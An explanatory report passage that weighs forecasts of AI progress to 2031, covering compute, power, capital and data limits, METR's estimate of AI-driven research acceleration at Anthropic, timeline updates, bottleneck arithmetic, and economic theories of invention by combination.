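A trend such as the growth in METR's time horizon continues only as long as its causes do. AI has advanced partly because companies have bought more and more chips, electricity and data, and sceptics argue that none of these can keep growing so fast. Many people inside the AI companies expect progress to speed up instead, because AI now does a growing share of the research that improves AI. Both effects could occur, so a forecast for 2031 depends on which is larger.

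### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The latest estimates suggest that growth may be slowing. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate of any model, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations according to Our World in Data. That is less than twice the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released 14 months earlier. Growth of fivefold a year would have produced a more than sixfold increase over that period. But about half of the notable models in Epoch's database, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so a larger training run may be missing from these figures.

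*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold across the industry each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the launch of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

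If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, it takes log 10 ÷ log g years to grow tenfold.

| Growth each year | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | about 7,800-fold |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | about 3,100-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | about 98-fold |

Forecasters often assume that a model's general ability rises by a similar amount each time compute grows tenfold. On that assumption, the fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth halves the yearly gain from extra compute.

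Training runs have so far grown faster than the supply of chips, but they can't do so for long. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. If the computing power used in a training run then grew fivefold a year, its share of the world's total would double annually. A share that started at 3% would reach 100% in just over five years.

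### Power, money and data

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the state of New York. One of the largest sites, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost around $35 billion. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by about 380. Even if chips delivered ten times as much computing per watt and per dollar, the largest site would need about 42 gigawatts and cost about $1.3 trillion. Companies can find enough electricity more easily by spreading a training run over several sites, but this doesn't reduce the total cost.

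Money is already becoming tight. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep increasing spending faster than income, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, and lenders will want evidence that AI is profitable. Demand seems strong enough for now. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. This should attract investment, but it also forces a company with too few chips to choose between serving customers and running experiments.

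The supply of text is limited too. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would run out of suitable public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. Developers have partly avoided this problem by training models on tasks that a computer can grade, which provides new data as long as someone can invent new tasks. The shortage is likely to matter most in work where grading needs an expert's judgement.

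These limits make each doubling harder to pay for than the last, rather than stopping growth on a particular date. The strain should therefore be greatest in the early 2030s, but by then companies may have found ways to get more from each chip.

### More from the same chips

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. The two growth rates can differ because a chip running a language model spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. Newer chips have more memory and read it faster, so they can produce more text than their calculation speed suggests. The gain matters for research as well as for customers, because companies now use large numbers of agents to write code and run experiments.

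Prices have fallen even faster. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says the price has fallen faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. These figures measure how cheaply a company can match the best model of a year ago, which is easier than building a better one.

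At the frontier, the important question is how far better algorithms can make up for slower growth in compute. Analysts combine the two as "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency with which developers use it. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and that efficiency triples, which is close to the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues estimated for language models in 2024. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If growth in training compute falls to 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold, which is about a quarter slower when counted in factors of ten.

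Algorithms would have to improve sixfold a year instead of threefold to restore 15-fold growth. Algorithmic progress would then have to be about 1.6 times as fast, because log 6 is about 1.6 times log 3. If training compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 times as fast. Companies could not have hired enough good researchers to do that in 2024. They now hope that AI will do much of the work.

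### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

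Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

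This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models' results alone could also be explained by Anthropic making one sudden jump with Claude Mythos in April and otherwise improving at the old rate. The company's internal models are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had suggested that an unusually large rise in training compute might explain Mythos's scores. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

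METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers advance faster. METR took no payment and disclosed the redactions, so there is little reason to doubt its honesty. But its researchers wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge how well they chose among them.

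Anthropic's statements suggest that it was not exaggerating its speed. In a public document in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version of the document put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy recognises "dramatically accelerated progress" at a factor of two, so the company had some reason to prefer a slightly lower number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that July's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

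### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) derives this in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

AI progress comes from growth in training compute as well as from researchers' improvements to algorithms, and compute growth has not sped up. If compute used to account for between a third and a half of progress, and its contribution stays the same, algorithms must improve between 2.5 and 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

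Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. With the same compute, a company would then need four times the labour to double the rate of discovery and nine times the labour to triple it.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months each further improvement takes more work to find. This raises Cotra's estimate of the necessary speed-up to about tenfold. She compares such a speed-up to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

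Anthropic's staff say internal models speed them up about 12-fold, but people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as METR's trial with programmers showed. METR (2026) treated staff surveys as weak evidence when it reviewed an earlier risk report in May. The amount of code produced is also an unreliable guide. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

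Cotra's result is also very sensitive to its starting point. If Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, her first two steps imply that researchers are 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast. That would still be a remarkable gain from tools that barely existed three years earlier, but it would not suggest that AI was about to replace the researchers.

### From a speed-up to a date

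The AI Futures Project turned METR's estimate into a forecast within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took a doubling in the pace of progress, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They then asked when this would lead to a "superhuman AI researcher", a milestone they define as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

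They tried several methods. One extrapolated "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, and gave July or September 2027. Another extended the trend in how much of its research Anthropic had automated, and gave late 2027. A third used the speed-ups that staff reported and gave mid-2028. The group also ran its full simulation of AI progress and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate for November. Half of those reached a superhuman researcher by February 2027. Also requiring that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May made the dates later, because it implied slower growth than the simulation would otherwise have assumed.

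All the group's members now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher standard than AGI, so their forecast for AGI must be at least as early.

The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it seems, because all of them depend heavily on data from one company and several use the same estimate of its acceleration. If that estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early. The group's earlier work is another reason for caution. In August, even its most aggressive simulation, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. For someone who trusted that figure, evidence ten times as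 likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't would raise the chance from 4% to only about 29%. Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that the simulation was wrong. They may well be right, but they had not yet established why it was wrong.

The group has moved its forecasts both earlier and later since it published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The milestones in the table differ slightly. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, and it should arrive before a superhuman researcher.

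| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 for AGI | 2030 for a superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 for an automated coder | Early 2032 for an automated coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 for an automated coder | Mid-2030 for an automated coder |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 for a superhuman researcher | Later than Kokotajlo's |
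| November 2026 | Probably 2027 for a superhuman researcher | Probably 2027 for a superhuman researcher |

The forecasts moved later in December 2025 mainly because a new simulation assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. They moved earlier in the spring because, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), time horizons were growing faster than the group had thought, and Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The August revision was small. METR then published its report, which was directly relevant to the assumption behind the December delay.

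Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and this group explains its reasons unusually well. But a median forecast that moves by years after a single report could move back after the next one.

### Evidence that AI is still a weak researcher

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, Decrypt reported in October 2026. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

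In a late November interview covered by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. By this he meant AI that helps to build its successors. The two statements can be reconciled. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old pace, and a steady index would then hide a large contribution from AI. Things may also have changed quickly at DeepMind, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely to a journalist.

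Direct tests of AI as an independent researcher have mostly gone badly. In Owen's experiment, the better of two models achieved only 15% of the gain from a training method devised by humans, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Two newer models that already knew about the method did better but still fell short of it, so the difficulty was partly in carrying out the idea as well as in coming up with it.

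In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a test in which five models were given 25 research challenges, with 12 hours and powerful chips for each. The models had to design their own experiments and decide how to measure success, and all five fell below the target.

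These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI can already replace a research team, but much weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because a company can get a lot of help from agents that never have an important idea. At Anthropic, people can choose the idea and notice when a result makes no sense, while agents write the code, launch the experiments and look for errors. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

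### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

How far can AI speed up research while people still do part of it? Computer engineers answer questions of this kind with a formula known as Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and let s be how many times faster it does that work. The whole process then becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a project used to take 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to eight, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 days. It runs about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never run more than five times faster.

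| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The formula provides a check on what companies report. A true 12-fold speed-up would require AI to have taken over at least 92% of the researchers' original work, even if it did its share instantly. This is hard to believe when researchers still spend their days choosing experiments and reviewing code, unless AI has also made those tasks much faster. A three- or fourfold speed-up is easier to believe, and it would be enough to explain an acceleration near the lower end of METR's range.

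The formula can also mislead anyone who treats p, the share of the work AI does, as fixed. When that share rises from 80% to 90%, the ceiling doubles from five to ten, and it doubles again at 95%. A company might see modest gains for years and then very large ones as AI takes over the last few tasks. If those tasks need an ability that AI lacks, such as learning from months of experience on one project, the gains will level off instead. Progress on tests can't show which will happen, because tests cover the remaining tasks worst.

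Economists worry most about experiments as a bottleneck, because a training run takes time and chips no matter who planned it. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, making the thinking instant would only double the project's speed. Cotra's square-root assumption allows larger gains. Under it, ten times the labour makes discovery about 3.2 times as fast, and there is no ceiling, because researchers with more time to think can design smaller experiments and avoid useless ones. METR saw no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back, but Anthropic redacted this part of METR's evidence.

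### The case for long timelines

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked together at Epoch AI, presented one of the best-developed cases for slower AI progress in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Erdil's median date for AI that could do every remote job was about 2045. Both still expect AI to transform the economy eventually. They founded Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI with the aim of automating all work.

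Erdil and Besiroglu based part of their argument on compute. Over the previous decade or so, training compute had grown by many factors of ten, and AI had gained a few major abilities, such as playing difficult games and writing fluently. They thought AI would need several more abilities of that importance to replace a remote worker, including working coherently on long projects, but that compute could grow by only a few more factors of ten before AI consumed a large share of the world's output. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, three more factors of ten would take seven and a half years, until about the middle of 2034.

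Erdil and Besiroglu also doubted that automated researchers could keep progress going with the chips they already had. The number of researchers and the amount of compute grew together, so we can't tell from history how much researchers would achieve if compute stopped growing. The two suspected that researchers would achieve far less. They compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Steam power mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, finance and law, and none of these would have gone far alone.

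Their view of long projects has held up worst. Within two years of the interview, time horizons on test tasks had grown from about an hour of skilled work to more than a day. Their expectation that growth in compute would slow is holding up better, as the chip sales suggest. METR's findings seriously challenge their view of automated research but don't refute it. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but the company's compute was still growing, and nobody has yet seen what AI researchers can do without that growth.

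AGI could arrive by the end of 2031 without an intelligence explosion. If AI gives no further help and the slowdown in compute reduces progress by a quarter, as in the example of effective compute, the next five years would bring as much progress as 3.7 years at the old pace. Even if the speed-up from AI never compounded, they would bring 6.5 years' worth at 1.3 times the old pace, and ten years' worth at Anthropic's estimated pace. At the end of 2016, ten years before this period starts, the best language models could barely write a coherent paragraph.

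## How do new technologies arise from combinations of old ones?

Estimates of research speed, such as METR's for Anthropic, mostly measure how quickly companies improve methods they already use. They can't include gains from new combinations of methods or of whole technologies. Economists and biologists have studied invention by combination for decades. Their theory gives good reasons to think that any list of possible routes to AGI is incomplete, but it is a poor guide to when someone will find a missing one.

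### Inventions made from other inventions

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur describes a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose. He argues that people make new technologies by combining existing ones, and that each new technology can become part of later ones. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. The most advanced chipmaking machines weigh 180 tons and combine parts from 5,000 suppliers.

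Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested the idea in a computer simulation in 2006. Their program began with one simple logic gate and wired copies of it together at random. Whenever a circuit met one of the needs on a list, the program kept it and could use it as a part in later circuits. It eventually produced circuits that add two eight-bit numbers. Random wiring would practically never have found one directly, because there are about 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ different ways for 16 inputs to determine nine outputs. When Arthur and Polak took the simpler needs off the list, the complicated circuits did not appear. An invention that looks very distant may therefore be quite close if the simpler inventions it is built from are useful in themselves.

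*Scientific Creativity* cites an analysis of 100 major discoveries and 100 historic inventions, which found that all of them were combinations. This is weak evidence for the theory, since almost anything with parts can count as a combination. Arthur also thought that some novelty comes from discovering natural effects, such as X-rays, and learning to use them. To test the theory, we need to know how many combinations there are, how many of them work and how quickly people can try them.

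### Why possibilities outrun any list

Suppose that inventors have n components and that a design can include or leave out each one. There are 2ⁿ possible selections. One of these contains nothing and n of them contain only a single component, so the number of combinations of two or more is

2ⁿ − n − 1.

Ten components allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty allow 1,048,555. A forecaster who worked nonstop and considered each combination for one minute would need about 17 hours for ten components and about two years for twenty.

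Even these counts are too low, because people can join the same components in different ways, such as using a motor to drive a pump or a pump to cool a motor. But the counts also include a vast number of useless combinations. Jones recounts that when the economist Paul Romer presented such numbers at a seminar, his colleague George Akerlof asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. The arithmetic proves that nobody can examine every possibility in advance, but it doesn't show how many of the unexamined ones are any good.

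### When ideas stop being scarce

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares invention to the work of an agricultural research station, where breeders cross existing plants to get better ones. Researchers combine existing ideas, find out which combinations work, and add those to the stock of ideas they can combine next.

The economist Matt Clancy illustrates the model with numbers in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. Researchers start with 100 ideas and test every pair, and 1% of the pairs work. In each later round, they test only the new pairs.

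| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million |

If testing a pair costs $1 million, the sixth round costs $1.6 trillion, or about 7.5% of US output in 2020. The seventh would cost more than seven times the country's entire output. From then on, researchers can test only a small part of the available pairs, and adding more makes almost no difference.

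Weitzman's model expresses this in one formula. As Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate it, the number of useful new ideas in a given period is

H × π(R/H).

H is the number of new combinations, R is total spending on research, and π is the chance that a combination becomes useful, which depends on how much researchers spend on it. Suppose spending x million dollars on a combination gives it an x/(1 + x) chance of becoming useful. A budget of $100 million, split evenly, then produces about nine useful ideas from ten combinations, 50 from a hundred, 91 from a thousand and just under 100 from a million. Beyond that, more combinations add almost nothing, but doubling the budget still doubles the number of useful ideas.

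Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is less our ability to generate ideas than our ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form". This weakens the simplest argument that unforeseen combinations could speed up AI progress. If AI companies already have more promising ideas than they can afford to test, one more promising technology will barely change their rate of progress, unless it is far better than those ideas or makes testing cheaper.

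The conclusion depends on how much it costs to develop combinations. Growth in Weitzman's model can stop if they get steadily more expensive to develop, and can become explosive if they get cheaper fast enough.

### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. People with wheels, axles and boxes can make a cart, but they need an engine to make a car. Each step brings new things within reach, so the adjacent possible grows as people explore it.

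Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a mathematical version of this theory of the adjacent possible, or TAP:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i), with the sum running from i = 2 to i = Mₜ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- Mₜ is the number of things that exist at step t.
- μ is the share of them that disappear or become obsolete at each step.
- i is the number of things in a combination.
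- C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of Mₜ.
- αᵢ is the share of those combinations that produce something new at each step. It usually falls as i rises, because it is harder to make many parts work together.

If nothing disappears and every combination works, two things become three, then seven, then 127, then about 10³⁸. If fewer combinations work, there is a long period with few new things before growth becomes rapid. The table shows the average wait for the next new thing if one in 10,000 combinations of any size succeeds at each step.

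| Things that exist | Combinations of two or more | Steps until the next new thing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 26 | 385 |
| 10 | 1,013 | 10 |
| 15 | 32,752 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1,048,555 | 0.01 |

Every new thing at least doubles the number of combinations, so the wait for the next one is at most half as long as the wait before. The total stays almost flat for thousands of steps and then explodes. Cortês and colleagues calculate that, at this success rate, a system starting with two things takes about 7,800 steps to explode, while one starting with ten takes only 20.

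The equation wrongly counts the same combinations again at every step, so an invention such as the cart is added repeatedly. Correcting this makes little difference. With the correction, Cortês and colleagues get the sequence 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10¹⁷ if every combination works. Obsolescence matters more, because a high enough value of μ eliminates the whole stock of technologies, though a lower value only delays the explosive growth.

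Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used a model of this type to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people had been combining and modifying goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and that this was bound to produce a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff. But even if a takeoff was inevitable, it could have come in many different centuries, and the model doesn't explain its timing. The model also doesn't easily explain why income per person in the richest economies has since grown at a fairly steady rate for about a hundred years, with no further explosion. Weitzman's limit on research spending is one possible reason for this steady growth.

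### What patents show

In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) looked for combinations of technologies in American patents granted from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, and when the Patent Office adds one, it relabels the older patents it applies to.

Of these patents, 77% had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but by the end of the period only about 12% did. About 60% of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used, and this share hardly changed in two centuries. But entirely new codes became much rarer after about 1870, so most later inventors were combining technologies that already had a code.

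The 60% is less remarkable than it seems, because 161,000 codes allow nearly 13 billion pairs, so inventors who chose codes at random would almost never repeat a combination. The other 40% is the surprising figure, since it shows how often inventors reuse existing combinations. Many new combinations are also quite conservative. By the end of the period, about half of the patents with several codes had all of them in a single broad class of technology. Even the patent for recombinant DNA, a founding invention of biotechnology, had 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

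Old technologies remain useful for a surprisingly long time. Youn and colleagues found that 89% of all codes had appeared in patents applied for since 2000, so a forecaster who looks only at the newest technologies will miss many of the technologies available to combine. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) does allow for the possibility that inventions use older innovations less and less, and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that such ageing can prevent an explosion in some models.

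This is good evidence that inventors work largely by combination, but it doesn't confirm the TAP equation. The number of patents has grown roughly exponentially, which is far slower than the explosive growth the equation predicts. Youn and colleagues also did not measure whether the inventions were any good.

### Why unfamiliar combinations are risky

Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it. He argued that inventors who experiment with unfamiliar parts and combinations produce less useful inventions on average, because they have less experience of what works, but that their results also vary more. New combinations did vary more in how often they were cited.

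Unfamiliar combinations of technologies can be more likely to produce breakthroughs than familiar ones, even if they are less useful on average. Suppose that usefulness follows a bell curve for both kinds, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 for familiar combinations, and an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 4 for unfamiliar ones. If a breakthrough needs a score above 16, 0.13% of familiar combinations and 2.3% of unfamiliar ones reach it. A company that wants a dependable product should therefore choose a familiar combination, but someone trying to predict breakthroughs should pay more attention to unfamiliar ones, even though most of them disappoint.

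In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) tested this on a much larger scale, using nearly 20 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents. For each year, they trained a model on earlier work to predict which subjects researchers would combine next. They built the model on the assumption that researchers tend to combine subjects that are popular and already close together. Given one real combination of subjects and one random one, the model picked the real one at least 95% of the time. Shi and Evans called a paper surprising if the model had given its combination a low probability.

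A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 10% most cited of its year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising combinations of subjects were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those that drew on the most surprising mixtures of journals were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were most surprising in both ways became hits. The most surprising patents were about twice as likely as others to be hits.

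Shi and Evans could study only published work, which leaves out failed experiments and rejected papers, so these figures don't mean that half of all wild ideas succeed. Citations also measure attention, not only value. With these reservations, the results fit Fleming's account well, since unfamiliar combinations can fail often and still produce a high share of hits among the few that survive.

Shi and Evans also found that surprising successes most often came from scientists who took a method from their own field to readers in a distant one. Biomedical papers of this kind were up to 3.5 times as likely to be hits. This did not hold for patents, whose inventors routinely cross such boundaries. For science, the finding is a reason not to rely only on a field's own experts when forecasting, because they may not know the outsider's method exists.

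### More combinations don't guarantee a leap

Jones explains steady growth differently from Weitzman. He treats the quality of each combination as a random draw and assumes that people use only the best one they have found. If high quality is rare enough, finding something better soon becomes very difficult. For example, if quality follows a bell curve, half of all draws are above average, but only about one in 3.5 million is more than five standard deviations above it.

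The number of possible combinations can grow exponentially while progress stays ordinary. If the chance that a combination exceeds a given quality falls exponentially as that quality rises, the best of K combinations improves in proportion to the logarithm of K. With n ingredients there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the logarithm of 2ⁿ is n × log 2, so the best combination improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. Going from ten ingredients to twenty multiplies the number of combinations by about a thousand but only doubles the quality of the best one.

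The answer changes if outstanding combinations are less rare. Under a Pareto distribution, which has many more extreme values, the best of K draws improves in proportion to K^(1/β), where a smaller β means more of them. With β = 2, a thousand times as many combinations make the best one about 32 times as good. Jones prefers the version in which extreme successes are rare. It implies that steady growth needs an ever larger flow of valuable ideas, and the yearly numbers of patents and academic publications have indeed risen substantially. But this evidence is about whole economies. The case for a sudden leap in AI depends heavily on the distribution for methods of building it, which nobody has measured.

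### Can the theory predict a date?

The TAP equation gives a date only if we know how often combinations succeed. Cortês and colleagues tried a version in which each extra part makes success *a* times less likely. Starting with two things, the explosion came after 18 steps when *a* was 10, after 144 when it was 100 and after 1,392 when it was 1,000. A forecaster who misjudged *a* by a factor of ten would get the number of steps wrong by nearly as much, and would also have to guess how many years each step takes.

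Past growth may not help predict when an explosion will come. In another version of the model, people also improve single inventions without combining them, and the total grows by a steady 1% a step for about 200 steps before it explodes. Until then, the curve looks like ordinary exponential growth, with almost no warning of the explosion. Cortês and colleagues conclude that it is "essentially impossible to predict in advance the timing" of such an explosion. This is a problem both for people who say that combinations will bring AGI by 2031 and for those who say that smooth trends rule this out.

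The equation also predicts only the number of inventions, not what they will be. Even a perfect forecast of how many new technologies would exist in 2031 would not show whether one of them was a way for AI to retain what it learns from experience. Shi and Evans's model does predict particular combinations, but distinguishing real combinations from random ones 95% of the time is not nearly enough to identify the next breakthrough. At that rate, an average real combination would rank below about 50,000 of every million random ones. Breakthroughs would be even harder to identify, because they are often the combinations to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities.

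Once someone has thought of a good combination, making it work takes time. Edison tried thousands of materials before he found a suitable filament for the light bulb, and factory owners needed decades to reorganise their buildings around electric motors. Software can be much quicker. Zeng and colleagues' harness for ARC-AGI-3, which joined a language model to programs that the model wrote and tested, appeared within about four months of the test. Combinations of existing software could therefore affect a forecast for 2031 even if nobody thinks of them until 2030. A combination that needs new sensors, factories or years of safety trials would probably have to be in development already to affect that forecast.

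### AI as a way to search for combinations

If the main limit is the ability to find and develop good combinations, AI might relax it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built a model of economic growth in which AI predicts which combinations have the most potential. Suppose 100 out of a million candidates are useful and a laboratory can test 1,000 a year. Testing at random, it will find one useful candidate about every ten years. If AI narrows the field to 10,000 candidates that include half of the useful ones, the laboratory will find five a year, 50 times as many.

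Agrawal and colleagues don't expect this advantage to grow without limit, because as knowledge grows, the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any AI to search efficiently. They think AI can also help by pointing researchers to existing knowledge they would otherwise have missed. This could matter a good deal if many successes come from bringing a method into a distant field.

Better predictions can also move the bottleneck to a later stage. In *Superhuman science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl show that AI can either increase or reduce the demand for testing. A laboratory may need fewer tests because its first few candidates succeed, or run more because each is more likely to be worth the money. Oettl makes the related argument in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026) that AI's economic value depends on which part of the production process it improves.

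In materials science, for example, Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of these structures. GNoME had produced candidates far faster than chemists could make them and find uses for them, which is the situation Weitzman described.

AI may also be worst at finding the combinations that would surprise us most. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, which had 100 research group leaders evaluate AI-generated ideas, acknowledges this problem. Its method paired concepts that had already appeared at least nine times in the literature, which favours established topics and can miss ideas that are just emerging.

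AI research is unusually well suited to automated search because agents can propose a combination, write the code and run the experiment on the same computers, whereas an AI working on chemistry has to wait for laboratory experiments. This is one reason to take METR's estimate for Anthropic seriously, even though there is little comparable evidence for the rest of science. But the agents in Owen's test for Epoch AI were poor at finding the idea worth developing, even though they could try many.

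## Did forecasters foresee the combinations behind recent AI progress?

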